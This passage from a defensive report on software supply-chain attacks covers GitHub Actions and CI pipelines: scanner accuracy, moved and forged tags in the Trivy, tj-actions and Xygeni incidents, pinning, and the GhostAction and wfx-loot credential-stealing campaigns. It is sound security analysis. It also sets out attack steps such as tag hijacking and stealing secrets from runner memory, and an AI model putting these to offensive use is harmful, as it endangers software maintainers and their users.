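| Known vulnerable component | An action has a published flaw | 8 |
| Artifact integrity | A job uses a stored file without checking it | 7 |
| Secrets exposure | A secret appears openly or goes to too many jobs | 4 |
| Privileged trigger | An outsider can start a job that has special access | 3 |
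| Control flow | A faulty condition lets a job run when it shouldn't | 0 |

The scanner zizmor has rules for all ten classes but found nothing in three: control flow, runner compatibility and known vulnerable components. In the same workflows, the scanner actionlint reported 2,094 compatibility problems, and Boost Security's poutine reported 121 vulnerable components.

The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of a scanner's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real weaknesses it finds.

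| Scanner | Weaknesses compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | Seven classes shared with poutine | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| poutine | The same seven classes | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| scorecard | Permissions, injection, privileged triggers | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| actionlint | The five classes it covers | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| semgrep | Injection | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| semgrep | Privileged triggers | 1.00 | 0.33 |
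| ggshield | Secrets exposure | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| frizbee | Unpinned dependencies | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| pinny | Unpinned dependencies | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| scharf | Unpinned dependencies | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| scorecard | Unpinned dependencies | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| zizmor | Unpinned dependencies | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Manual review found 71 weaknesses in the seven classes that zizmor and poutine both cover. By these figures, zizmor found about 42 of them, but a developer would have had to read roughly 180 reports to find them. poutine made only about 14 reports, and about eight were correct. A busy team might still prefer poutine, because people tend to stop reading a tool's reports when most of them are wrong.

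Some of these figures rest on very few cases. Semgrep's recall of 0.33 for privileged triggers means it found one of three cases, so the study can't show which scanner would best catch the kind of mistake that exposed Trivy's token. Most of the scanner versions date from mid-2025, and the scanners may have improved since.

Fares and colleagues recommend actionlint and poutine as a minimum, then a scanner for unpinned dependencies, and finally semgrep. That minimum seems too low because neither tool checks for unpinned dependencies, by far the most common weakness in the sample and the one that let attackers spread altered actions. A team that can add only one more scanner should probably choose pinny or scharf. Both ran almost instantly and can fix what they find. semgrep took a median of 28 seconds per workflow, while most of the others took less than half a second.

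### Do more security tools help?

Some security specialists worry that each added scanner gives attackers another way in. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* points out that scanners often have wide access and that people rarely watch what scanners do while running. The article lists four earlier or related attacks, but only one, on Trivy, involved a vulnerability scanner. The March campaign as a whole is better evidence for the worry, since the attackers hijacked the scanners of two security companies within five days. LiteLLM's security-test job shows how much a hijacked scanner might reach.

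Others worry more about the flaws that go unfound without scanning. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports flaws that researchers at the security company Wiz found in LiteLLM's own code. One let anyone start a session with a made-up token through the part of LiteLLM that connects AI models to outside tools. The researchers confirmed that attackers could exploit it on hundreds of gateways open to the internet. Another let a logged-in user run commands with full control of the machine. The researchers also scanned about 3,000 public gateways and found that 9.6 percent accepted a default master key or required no login.

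These flaws remained in the code despite an outside review. In March, Dholakia and Jaff wrote that they had so far found no way to attack the gateway without logging in. Either the review missed the first flaw or LiteLLM's developers introduced it later. Either possibility is a reason to check the code repeatedly.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) recommends scanning a web application's built files before deployment, as well as its source code, because the pipeline may insert secrets that were never in the source. This second scan can catch those secrets and stop the deployment, but it can't catch secrets that the application fetches later.

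Fares and colleagues also tend to favour more tools. They treat missing security checks as a weakness in itself, and scorecard flagged 2,638 of the 2,722 workflows on that basis. But they did not account for the access that each additional scanner would give its publisher, so their study can't show whether adding one is worthwhile.

The Wiz researchers found the flaws by using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to examine LiteLLM's published source code, which they could do without LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Similarly, Fares and colleagues ran all nine workflow scanners on a laptop. This is strong evidence for scanning, but it doesn't support running scanners where they can reach release credentials. Most of the disagreement disappears once a team can scan without giving the scanner access to anything an attacker would want to steal.

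Scanning also can't replace acting on known problems. Boost Security had detected Trivy's unsafe workflow three months before the theft, and LiteLLM knew in May that it needed to revoke the exposed master key. LiteLLM added zizmor after the March attack, but zizmor checks GitHub workflow files, so it would not have examined the CircleCI line that installed Trivy. It also could not have revoked the key that led to the October attack.

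### Choosing what to do with each tool

Once the inventory is complete, a team has five choices for each row.

A tool is worth keeping where it is if it needs nearly everything it can reach and someone uses its results. One example is an action that fetches code for a test job whose only secret is a read-only token.

**Isolation** suits a tool that the pipeline needs but that can run without the pipeline's credentials, such as a vulnerability scanner that must check an image before release or a scanner that searches finished files for secrets. After the March attack, LiteLLM began separating its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, and it released version 1.83.0 from the new pipeline on March 30.

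A team can **run the tool outside the release path** if its results can wait. For example, a developer can run a workflow scanner on a laptop before proposing a change, or the team can run it every night in a separate repository with no secrets. But such a scan can't stop a bad release unless someone reads the results in time. The laptop must not hold release credentials either, because a compromised scanner could steal them from there.

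**Replacing a tool** makes sense if another can do the same work with less access. A short command may be enough to replace an action that does one simple thing. Switching to another publisher's tool without reducing access helps much less. For example, Trivy and KICS can both check infrastructure settings, but a team that switched from Trivy to the KICS action after March 19 could have run malicious code again on March 23.

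A tool is worth removing if nobody acts on its findings, another tool already covers them, or the project has stopped using it. Having one fewer dependency protected LiteLLM in May, when attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's service and doesn't install the package. When a team removes a tool, it should also revoke every credential the tool held, since copies may still work after the tool is gone.

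## Fixing which version of a tool runs

A team that keeps a tool still has to control which copy of it runs. The usual defence is to pin the tool to a hash, which works well against moved tags but leaves several gaps.

### How a trusted tag comes to run malicious code

Suppose a workflow contains the line `uses: xygeni/xygeni-action@v5`. When the job starts, the runner looks up which commit the tag `v5` points to, then downloads and runs that commit. An attacker can take advantage of this in four steps:

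1. Steal a token or key that can write to the action's repository.
2. Create a commit containing malicious code. It doesn't have to be on any of the repository's branches. A commit left over from a closed pull request will do, and so will one in a fork, because GitHub makes a fork's commits available through the original repository.
3. Move the tag to the new commit with a forced push, which overwrites the old pointer.
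4. Wait for other projects to run their next builds.

The victim's workflow file stays the same, so the victim has no change to review. The action's owner may not notice either. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, reports that GitHub's audit log omits tag changes for organisations on its free plan.

The attack on Xygeni's action shows how easily an owner can miss a moved tag. According to Xygeni's *Security Incident Report*, on March 3, 2026, an attacker opened three malicious pull requests within half an hour, using one stolen identity to try to approve the other's work. The rules protecting the main branch blocked all three, but they don't cover tags, so the attacker was able to move the `v5` tag to a commit left over from the third request. Xygeni checked its main branch, concluded that it had stopped the attack, and learned about the tag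 from outsiders six days later.

It is unclear whether anyone ran the malicious code. Sharma (2026), in *xygeni-action Compromised*, warned that the attack affected every repository using `v5`. Xygeni says outside researchers counted more than 137 such repositories, but its own search, which could not cover private repositories, found no public ones running that version. Xygeni also says most customers run its scanner in other ways, including through a service that pins the action to a hash, so the damage was probably small.

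### From a Java bug finder to Coinbase's AI agents

The attack on tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files changed in a pull request, began with SpotBugs, a program that looks for bugs in Java code. In December 2024, attackers used an unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow to steal a SpotBugs maintainer's access token. On March 11, 2025, they used that token to get into SpotBugs' main repository and steal the token of another maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog, a set of automated code-review tools. The second token let them move reviewdog's tags.

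At 18:42 UTC that day, the attackers moved the `v1` tag of reviewdog/action-setup to a malicious commit in a fork, and they moved it back 110 minutes later. In the meantime, the tj-actions pipeline ran an action that called `action-setup@v1`, which gave the attackers a token that could write to changed-files.

Their first known target was agentkit, an open-source framework from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets AI agents make blockchain transactions. On March 14, a week after the project started using changed-files, its pipeline ran a malicious version written specifically for Coinbase and leaked a token with write access to the agentkit repository. Coinbase removed the workflow within 90 minutes and told Unit 42 that the attack had caused no damage.

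Twenty minutes after Coinbase removed the workflow, the attackers pointed every changed-files tag to code that printed secrets in the build logs, which anyone could read if the repository was public. More than 23,000 repositories used the action, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the attack exposed secrets in only 218.

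### Forged commits and tags that came back

The attackers who hijacked Trivy's scanning action in March 2026 took more care to make the tags look normal. For each tag they moved, they took the project's latest code, replaced one file with their own version, and copied the author, dates and message from the commit the tag had originally pointed to. A user who checked the history might have seen what looked like a familiar maintainer's work from 2022.

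Git lets anyone write any name and date in a commit, so these details are weak evidence that it is genuine. Aqua Security lists missing signatures and inconsistent dates as better clues. GitHub had signed many of the original commits, but the forged ones were unsigned. A forged commit dated 2022 also had a parent commit from March 2026, which is impossible in a genuine history.

On May 18, 2026, attackers used a similar method on two actions that help maintainers manage issues and comments, both from a group called actions-cool. Sharma (2026) found in *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* that the attackers created 53 forged commits for one action in 3 minutes and 16 seconds, and 15 for the other in 39 seconds. Each commit message imitated the maintainers' usual style. The attackers must have automated the work to move that fast.

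GitHub disabled both repositories the next day, so workflows that used the actions failed before running any malicious code. But Zanki (2026) reported in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* that the tags still pointed to the malware when the repositories became available again on September 16. Old workflows began downloading it again without the attackers doing anything more.

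About 15,000 repositories depend on one of the two actions, according to the Russian news article *Отключённые GitHub Actions ожили с вредоносными тегами и снова начали красть секреты* (Antipov, 2026). It is not known how many referred to it by tag. GitHub had disabled both actions again by September 25, but it is still unknown why they came back. A team should therefore remove a disabled action from its workflows, or pin it to a commit known to be safe, even if the failing job seems harmless.

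### Pinning actions, containers and packages

The method depends on the kind of tool:

| Tool | Reference that can change | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub action | `aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.35.0` | `aquasecurity/trivy-action@57a97c7e7821a5776cebc9bb87c984fa69cba8f1` |
| Container image | `aquasec/trivy:0.69.3` | `aquasec/trivy@sha256:<digest>` |
| Python package | `litellm>=1.80` | `litellm==1.83.0 --hash=sha256:<hash>` |
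| Program installed by a command | `apt-get install trivy` | An exact version, checked against a hash stored in the project's repository |

The hash for an action must be the full 40 characters. GitHub stopped accepting shortened hashes in 2021, according to *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026). Developers often add the version number as a comment on the same line, because a hash doesn't show how old an action is. Administrators can also enforce pinning through a policy GitHub introduced in August 2025, under which a workflow fails if it tries to use an action without a full hash (GitHub, 2025).

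During the Trivy attack, the attackers repeatedly pointed the `latest` tag on Docker Hub to malicious images, once after Aqua's initial clean-up. For this reason, Docker recommends using a container image's hash, called a digest. But in the same notice, Docker tells affected users to "pin" to `aquasec/trivy:0.69.3`, which is a tag. That version was clean, but anyone who still had Aqua's publishing credentials could have replaced it.

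Packages need a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a project installs, including indirect dependencies. A lock file could have kept the malicious releases out of a project that used LiteLLM only through another AI framework. The pipeline has to install from the existing lock file, because creating a new one during the build may select the latest versions. In Python, the installer pip can refuse any file whose hash isn't listed.

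### Where pinning fails

Pinning an action to a hash fixes its own code but not the code of other actions it calls. Several reviewdog actions, including ones for checking shell scripts and spelling, called `action-setup@v1`. Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) warns that users of these actions could be affected whichever version they had chosen. Unit 42 found 3,047 public repositories that depended directly on `action-setup`, and 159,986 at the third level of indirect dependence. A team can avoid this problem by choosing actions that pin their own dependencies, or by copying an action into its own repository and pinning the calls there.

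A pinned action can also download a program when it runs. If the action installs the latest version of a scanner, a new malicious release will reach the pipeline even though the action's code hasn't changed. `trivy-action` has a default Trivy version, and Snyk records that on March 19 the attackers opened a pull request to raise it. A workflow should therefore specify the program's version as well as the action's hash. It should also check the downloaded file against a known hash where possible, since an attacker may be able to replace a file without changing its version number.

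A line that names a trusted action and a hash can still run a commit the action's maintainers never accepted, because GitHub makes commits from forks available through the original repository. Houwing notes that the security company Chainguard demonstrated these "impostor commits" in 2023. GitHub shows a warning on a commit's page if the commit isn't on any of the repository's branches, so reviewers can check for this by opening that page before accepting a new hash.

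Finally, a team may pin a version that is already malicious. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* accepts this risk when a project first pins dozens of actions, because having to inspect every commit might discourage the team from pinning at all. This seems right, since an unpinned workflow would run the same malicious commit. But a pinned workflow can keep running it after the owner has restored the tag, so the team should check the hashes soon after pinning.

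Later upgrades need more care. Many teams use Dependabot, a GitHub service that opens a pull request when a new version is available. The Eclipse Foundation advises reviewers to investigate when the hash changes but the version number doesn't, because someone may have moved the tag. A new hash is also suspicious if it points to a commit older than the release it supposedly represents.

Even when pinning works, it stops improvements from arriving automatically. When GitHub made its code-fetching action refuse unsafe uses of `pull_request_target`, it also added the protection to earlier releases, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026). Workflows that followed a major-version tag could receive the change without an edit, but a workflow pinned to an old hash would keep the old behaviour until someone updated the hash.

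### Immutable releases

Pinning relies on each user to act, but an action's owner can protect all its users by preventing tags from moving. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) describes a setting that locks a release's files and tag once the owner publishes it. Releases published before the owner turns the setting on can still be changed unless the owner republishes them. Locked releases stay locked even if the owner later turns the setting off.

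The setting doesn't cover tags without a release. GitHub advises owners who want to keep updating a tag such as `v1` not to create a release for it. This lets users receive compatible updates automatically, but it leaves the tags that many workflows use open to attack. Xygeni's `v5` was this kind of tag. Owners can add a separate rule against changing or deleting tags, but they would then have to stop moving tags like `v5` or exempt the account that moves them. An attacker who stole that account's credentials could use the exemption too.

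Owners may also have to change how they publish. The build tool GoReleaser did not adopt immutable releases until April 2026, because the setting applies to all new releases and the project was moving a single `nightly` tag to each day's build. Each nightly build now gets its own tag (caarlos0, 2026, *Moving to Immutable Releases*).

Advocates of immutable releases often cite tag 0.35.0, the only `trivy-action` tag the attackers did not change. Aqua credits GitHub's immutable releases in one part of its report, and elsewhere says the tag already pointed to the commit the attackers used as the base for their forgeries, and that replacing it might have drawn attention to the latest release. Snyk prefers the second explanation and says the attackers' automation skipped the tag. The Eclipse Foundation prefers the first and argues that the attack would have failed if every tag had been immutable.

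Aqua's and Snyk's explanations could both be true. Snyk's depends on how the attackers wrote their script, because they could have forged a commit on top of that base, as they did for the other tags. To show that immutability protected the tag, Aqua would need a record of a failed attempt to move it, and its report doesn't mention one. GitHub's documentation, which says that nobody can move a locked tag, is better evidence for immutable releases.

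Aqua also casts doubt on that protection, reporting that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to each poisoned tag and warning that the badge doesn't prevent forced pushes. But Aqua suggests that the attackers may have moved the tags before publishing them as immutable releases, which would have locked in the malicious code. Docker's report on the clean-up supports this explanation. It says that GitHub treated the moved tags as immutable, so Aqua couldn't reuse their names after deleting them and had to publish replacements beginning with `v`. An "Immutable" badge therefore isn't evidence that a tag was safe when GitHub locked it.

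### The chance of running a poisoned version

A project that fetches a tool by a changeable name at every build may or may not run a malicious version, depending on when it builds. If builds arrive at random at an average rate *r*, and the malicious version is available for a time *w*, the project should expect *rw* builds during that period. To find the chance of having none, divide the period into *n* short intervals. Each has a chance of about 1 − *rw*/*n* of passing without a build, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *rw*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rw*). The chance of running the malicious version at least once is therefore:

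P = 1 − e^(−*rw*)

For example, `trivy-action` was unsafe for about half a day. At ten builds a day, *rw* is 5 and the chance is about 99 percent. The table gives the results for other attacks and build rates.

| Time available | Example | 1 build a day | 10 builds a day | 100 builds a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | LiteLLM's own estimate for its malicious releases | 3% | 24% | 94% |
| 110 minutes | reviewdog/action-setup | 7% | 53% | Over 99% |
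| 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI's measurement for LiteLLM | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | Trivy 0.69.4 | 13% | 75% | Over 99% |
| 12 hours | `trivy-action` | 39% | 99% | Over 99% |

A project that ran ten builds a day and always installed the latest LiteLLM had about a one-in-four chance of exposure by LiteLLM's estimate of the timing, but nearly two in three by PyPI's. Large organisations should add up the builds of all their projects, since one exposed job may be enough to lose a shared credential.

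Builds don't run at random times, so a team investigating an attack should use its logs instead of the formula. A scan scheduled for 02:00 UTC every night would have run during the `trivy-action` attack but missed the period when Trivy 0.69.4 was available. The `trivy-action` attack began at 18:43 in Berlin and 10:43 in San Francisco, so a team that built only during local office hours would have been much safer in Berlin.

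Pinning a tool's version protects a project much more than faster detection does. If an unpinned project builds ten times a day, the malicious version would have to be removed within about seven minutes to bring the chance of running it below 5 percent. A pinned project picks up new code only when it upgrades. If a team upgrades a tool once a month at a random time, its chance of doing so during a 12-hour attack is about 2 percent, however often it builds.

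### Waiting before an upgrade

A team can reduce that chance further by waiting a few days before adopting a new version, so that others have time to find any malicious code. InfoQ reports that Dependabot now waits three days before proposing a routine upgrade. A three-day wait would have kept out Trivy 0.69.4 and both malicious LiteLLM releases from March, since all three were removed within hours.

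Delaying the adoption of new versions doesn't protect against attackers moving an old tag. A workflow that uses `trivy-action@0.28.0` runs whatever that tag points to, and the delay doesn't apply because the version number is old. Checking the commit date could also miss the change, since the Trivy attackers copied the original dates. In the actions-cool case, even the malicious commits were four months old when the repositories came back. To protect against both moved tags and malicious new versions, a team needs to pin its tools to commit hashes and wait before changing them.

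A three-day wait may not be enough. Xygeni's tag could have been malicious for up to six days before anyone reported it, and Codecov's altered script went unnoticed for two months in 2021. A longer wait would catch more attacks but leave known flaws in place for longer. Dependabot reduces this problem by handling updates for published vulnerabilities separately from routine ones, but a fix can still be delayed if its developers haven't published a warning about the flaw.

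Waiting to install a new release can help even if no other customer installs it first, because security companies examine releases on their own. According to Snyk's timeline, the security company Socket began raising alerts about the Trivy attack at about 19:15 UTC, roughly an hour and a half after it started. One commenter quoted by InfoQ similarly argues that a delay gives automated scanners time to work and doesn't depend on detection rules being up to date. Some programmers still object that waiting only works if somebody else goes first. The LiteLLM attack did come to light partly because the malware crashed a user's computer, and that might have taken longer if everyone had waited.

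A short wait before routine upgrades therefore seems worthwhile, provided someone can override it for an urgent fix. Whoever does should still read the changes and pin the new version, because attackers could disguise a malicious release as a security update.

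## Separating tools from release credentials

Pinning and waiting make it less likely that a malicious tool will run, but they can't rule it out. A team can limit the damage by keeping release credentials off the machines where outside tools run.

### How malicious steps find secrets

A compromised scanner can most easily find credentials in the job's environment variables, since a program normally passes these on to any program it starts. If a job sets a publishing token as a variable for all its steps, the scanner gets the token too. Login commands for cloud services and container registries also often save credentials in the user's home folder, where later steps can read them.

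A job's secrets are harder to protect in memory, where the runner's software holds them so that it can give each step the ones it needs. A step with administrator rights, which GitHub's hosted Linux runners allow, can search that memory and find secrets intended for other steps. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) reports that the Trivy malware did this to get secrets that GitHub hides in logs.

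GitHub replaces a secret with asterisks when a step prints it in the log. This helps when a developer prints a password by accident, but the step still has the real value. Houwing notes that GitHub's security researchers warned in 2021 that malicious code could print a secret in another form that GitHub wouldn't mask. Malware can also send the secret straight to an outside server.

### Separate jobs for scanning, building and publishing

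Because each job on GitHub's hosted service gets a new machine, a team can divide a release into jobs with different access:

1. The scan job reads the code. It has no secrets, and its token can't change anything.
2. The build job makes the package and records its hash. It has no publishing credential.
3. The publish job fetches the package, checks the hash and uploads the file. It runs no third-party tools except the registry's recommended upload program, which the team should pin.

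A scanner that has to check the finished package can run after the build, on a copy. The publish job should wait for the scan to pass but take the package from the build job, because a hijacked scanner could alter any file that passes through its own job.

Each extra job has to wait for a machine, install its tools again and transfer files. For a small Python package this may add a few minutes. Large container images and model files take longer to move, and the team may have to pay to store them between jobs. Companies that use their own runners also have to wipe or replace the machine after each job, or a job may have access to credentials left by an earlier one.

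The build job is still a weak point because it runs code from the project's build tools and other dependencies, any of which could change the package without a credential.

### Token permissions and human approval

A workflow can set the permissions of each job's token separately. In February 2023, GitHub made the token read-only by default, but only for new organisations and repositories. Owners of older ones have to change the setting themselves. They should also check whether workflows can approve pull requests. According to Houwing, GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but still allowed it by default, so a malicious workflow might give the approval that a project requires from a colleague.

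Restricting tokens has few drawbacks beyond some initial work, since jobs will fail until someone adds the permissions they need. But these limits apply only to the job's own token, not to a cloud key or publishing token that the project has stored as a secret.

GitHub offers environments, which hold secrets separately from the rest of the repository and give them only to jobs that meet conditions the project sets, such as approval by a named person or running from the main branch. GitHub (2025) made environments available on all its plans, for both public and private repositories, but a team with a private repository should still check that its plan includes required reviewers.

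Even with the branch condition, an environment open to any job from the main branch could give its secrets to an unsafe workflow started by `pull_request_target`. GitHub used to check the condition against the branch that the pull request came from, whose name the contributor chooses. Under GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), a job started by `pull_request_target` counts as coming from the project's default branch, which is usually the main one. Human approval keeps the secrets from such a workflow if the reviewer notices what started the job.

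Manual approval delays releases and requires someone to be available, so it may be impractical for projects that publish every night. The reviewer also needs to compare the commit and version with what the team meant to release, because a successful build looks the same whether or not a tool has tampered with it.

An approval step in a project's release pipeline does not stop attackers who upload directly to the package registry, as those who published the malicious LiteLLM versions to PyPI in March appear to have done. npm's staged publishing puts the check in the registry instead. InfoQ reports that npm holds a new version until a maintainer approves it and completes a second login step. An attacker who controls the workflow would still need to get past the maintainer's login.

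### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the stored token that an attacker could use for a direct upload. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub engineers Ose and Steindler (2026) say that removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline is the most effective step against credential theft. On GitHub, a job can prove its identity to a registry only if the workflow gives it a specific permission, so a team should give that permission only to the publish job.

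Setup is usually quick, but the registry has to support the team's pipeline service. npm, for example, added support for CircleCI only in 2026. Renaming or moving the workflow file can also break publishing until someone updates the registry's settings.

A team that switches to short-lived credentials should revoke its old publishing token once the new method works. In December 2024, attackers published two malicious Ultralytics releases through the project's own release workflow, then uploaded two more with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. Short-lived credentials offer little protection if hostile code reaches the publish job, as happened to the JavaScript project TanStack through a poisoned cache.

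### Caches

A cache stores downloaded packages and other files so that later jobs can run faster. It can also carry malicious files from a job that has no secrets to one that does. The Ultralytics attackers put commands in the name of a branch, which a workflow then pasted into a shell command. This gave them the access to alter the cache, and the release workflow built the first two malicious packages from the altered cache.

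GitHub closed the most direct route on June 26 (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). If someone without write access can start a job, that job can no longer save files to the cache of the project's default branch. The job can still read the cache, and if it tries to write, it logs a warning and continues. Projects that relied on such jobs to fill the cache now need a separate workflow to fill it.

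Jobs started by a push to the main branch or by a schedule can still write to the cache, and many projects run their scanners in these jobs. A poisoned scanner could therefore leave a malicious file in the cache for the next release, even if its own job had no secrets. An investigator might not find a record of this. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that GitHub's audit log documents an event for deleting a cache entry but none for creating one.

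Build and publish jobs are safest when they use no cache. Release builds will then take longer because they have to download everything again, but most projects release much less often than they test.

### Limits on outbound connections

Malware that has found a secret still has to send it out of the runner. GitHub said in its March roadmap that its hosted runners allow unrestricted outbound connections. It announced a firewall that would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so that malware with full control of the runner couldn't switch it off. By late July the firewall was in technical preview, but it only logged traffic. Large companies could already place hosted runners inside their own private networks on Microsoft's Azure cloud and apply their own rules there (GitHub, 2024).

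A list of allowed destinations works much better than a list of blocked ones. During the wfx-loot attack, researchers published the addresses of the attacker's servers. By about 05:30 UTC on November 12, new copies of the malware were sending stolen data to a Telegram chat instead, so blocking those addresses no longer stopped the theft.

Malware can get stolen data out of a pipeline even when the pipeline can connect to only a short list of allowed sites. The Trivy malware could upload stolen data to a new repository in the victim's own GitHub account, and most pipelines have to connect to GitHub. The tj-actions malware printed secrets in public logs, so it didn't need to send them to an outside server.

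The amount of work depends on the job. A vulnerability scanner may need only one or two addresses. A build that downloads packages from many places needs a longer list, and someone has to update it whenever a supplier changes an address. A team with limited time could start with the scan and publish jobs.

### LiteLLM's pipeline before and after

LiteLLM planned a redesign of its pipeline within days of the March attack:

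| | Before the attack | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | All steps in a shared CircleCI environment | Separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing |
| PyPI | Stored password and token | Trusted publishing through GitHub Actions |
| GitHub's container registry | Stored credential | Short-lived token |
| Trivy | Newest version at each scan | Fixed version, with a wait before upgrades |

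If the poisoned Trivy had run in the new security-scan environment, it could have read LiteLLM's source code, which is public, but it would have found no PyPI credential. Separate environments would not have helped if the attackers found the credential on a developer's computer, which is possible given the doubts about their route. Trusted publishing would have helped in that case, as long as LiteLLM had also revoked the old token.

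The plan leaves some gaps. Dholakia and Jaff don't mention replacing the stored Docker Hub password, and they don't list building as a separate stage. If LiteLLM builds its package in the publishing environment, its build tools run in the same place as the release credential. The integration tests may also need real keys for many AI providers. A malicious test tool could still steal those, so they should be separate keys with low spending limits.

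The new layout also works only if attackers can't change it. The October attacker held the organisation owner's token and could run new workflows at will.

### What a poisoned scanner could still do

A compromised scanner can report false results even if it has no access to secrets. It could mark a vulnerable package as safe, or delay an urgent release by reporting a serious flaw that doesn't exist. The attackers who hijacked Trivy let the real scan run because they wanted credentials and had no need to falsify its results. An attacker who wanted a particular flaw to remain in AI software might have more reason to falsify them.

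Running a second scanner from another publisher before important releases would make a false report easier to spot. A team could also test the scanner on a file with a known vulnerability. This would catch a scanner that reports nothing, but not one that hides only selected flaws.

The scanner can also copy whatever it checks. This matters little for public code, but a private container image may hold proprietary code or model weights. Restricting the scan job's outbound connections is therefore more important for private projects.

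### GhostAction and wfx-loot

Two campaigns in late 2026 got around the separation of jobs by using stolen GitHub accounts to change the workflows themselves.

GhostAction first appeared in September 2025, when attackers took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories. One victim was FastUUID, a package that LiteLLM depends on, though GitGuardian found no malicious release. The campaign returned a year later. According to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026), the attackers read a project's existing workflows to learn the names of its secrets, then added a workflow that collected them and presented it as a security audit. The workflow also searched the project's files and entire history for cloud and AI keys, including keys that developers had deleted years earlier.

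On October 8, the attackers used the account of Takashi Kitao, creator of the game engine Pyxel, to add the workflow to 27 repositories. Eight hours later, they used Henry Wu's account to add it to 318 more in 16 minutes. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) lists two of Wu's AI projects, pyllama and chatllama, among those affected. Some of the repositories had been inactive for a decade, so the attackers probably targeted every repository the accounts could access.

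The wfx-loot campaign began on November 10. The attacker first opened a harmless pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes" to test whether a stolen account could write to a repository. If it could and the settings allowed it, the attacker pushed a credential stealer, usually into an existing workflow. The attacker then reversed the change and deleted the record of the run, often within a minute. A missing number in the workflow's run history may be the only obvious sign of the attack.

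Reports of the two campaigns give very different totals, partly because they count different things:

| Campaign | What researchers counted | Repositories | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, August 31 to September 30 | Received the malicious workflow | 772 | GitGuardian |
| GhostAction, October 7 to 9 | Received the malicious workflow | Tens of thousands | Socket |
| wfx-loot | Received a test pull request | 61,764 | Aikido |
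| wfx-loot | Received the stealer | 8,093 | SafeDep |
| wfx-loot | Ran the stealer | At least 1,835 | Aikido |

Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) gives a much lower figure in its title than the "tens of thousands" that other outlets attribute to the company. Socket probably wrote the title when it knew about only the first two accounts, before it found more than 500. The workflow ran in some of the affected repositories, but there is no public count of how many.

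StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that the wfx-loot attacker pushed the stealer into thousands of repositories. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that it ran in at least 1,806, and Bailey (2026), in *wfx-loot*, gives Aikido's later figure of 1,835. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, says the stealer was pushed into tens of thousands of repositories, but this seems to confuse it with the test pull requests. *WFX Phantom* reports more than 63,000 of those tests by the morning of November 12.

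By these counts, the stealer ran in about 3 percent of the tested repositories. In most of the others, the attacker pushed nothing after the test, or the repository's settings or the account's permissions prevented the stealer from running. In 771 cases, the attacker hid the stealer in a package's installation script, so it would run only if someone installed the package. The true totals are higher, because the researchers could see only public repositories and SafeDep searched only the default branches of those repositories.

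It isn't clear how the wfx-loot attacker got the accounts. StepSecurity traced 173 of the test pull requests to tokens that GitHub had issued to the app of the cloud company Fly.io, but found no evidence of a break-in at Fly.io. The security company Hudson Rock matched 331 of the 978 usernames affected by an earlier campaign, Megalodon, to computers infected with password-stealing malware (The Hacker News, 2026). Similar malware could plausibly have supplied the accounts used in GhostAction and wfx-loot, but nobody has shown that it supplied most of them.

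### Which controls would have helped against stolen accounts

Pinning would not have helped against either campaign, because the attackers added their own code. Separate jobs would have given little protection to projects that stored secrets for the whole repository, because anyone who can add a workflow can write one that reads those secrets.

Requiring a colleague to review changes to the main branch would have blocked many of the malicious commits, but an attacker can push a workflow to a new branch and run it from there, as the wfx-loot attacker sometimes did. The stealer could also forge passing results for automated checks, according to Zorz, so a project that relied only on those checks could still have let the changes through.

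An environment that required approval from someone other than the person who started the job would have protected the secrets inside it on every branch. If people can approve their own jobs, one stolen account may be enough to get the secrets. With trusted publishing, there would have been no PyPI or npm token to steal. The attackers could still have tried to run the real release workflow, but that would have left a more visible trace and could have triggered an approval request.

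Limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations would have stopped the direct transfers in both campaigns. Teams should also turn off workflows in repositories they no longer use and delete the secrets stored there.

A release job may need to upload files to a cloud service, but it shouldn't be able to create keys or change who has access. The wfx-loot stealer used the access it found to create long-lived Amazon keys and add new ways to sign in to Microsoft's Azure, some of which keep working after the victim replaces every stolen secret.

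Old break-ins also made new ones easier. Zorz reports that owners of accounts affected by GhostAction faced a much higher risk from wfx-loot, whose stealer was found in workflow files left over from GhostAction in over 100 repositories. Aikido thinks different people probably ran the two campaigns. Either way, many owners had not removed a malicious workflow that had been in their repositories for weeks.

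### What GitHub now does by default

GitHub changed several of these settings during 2026:

| Protection | Date | On by default? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
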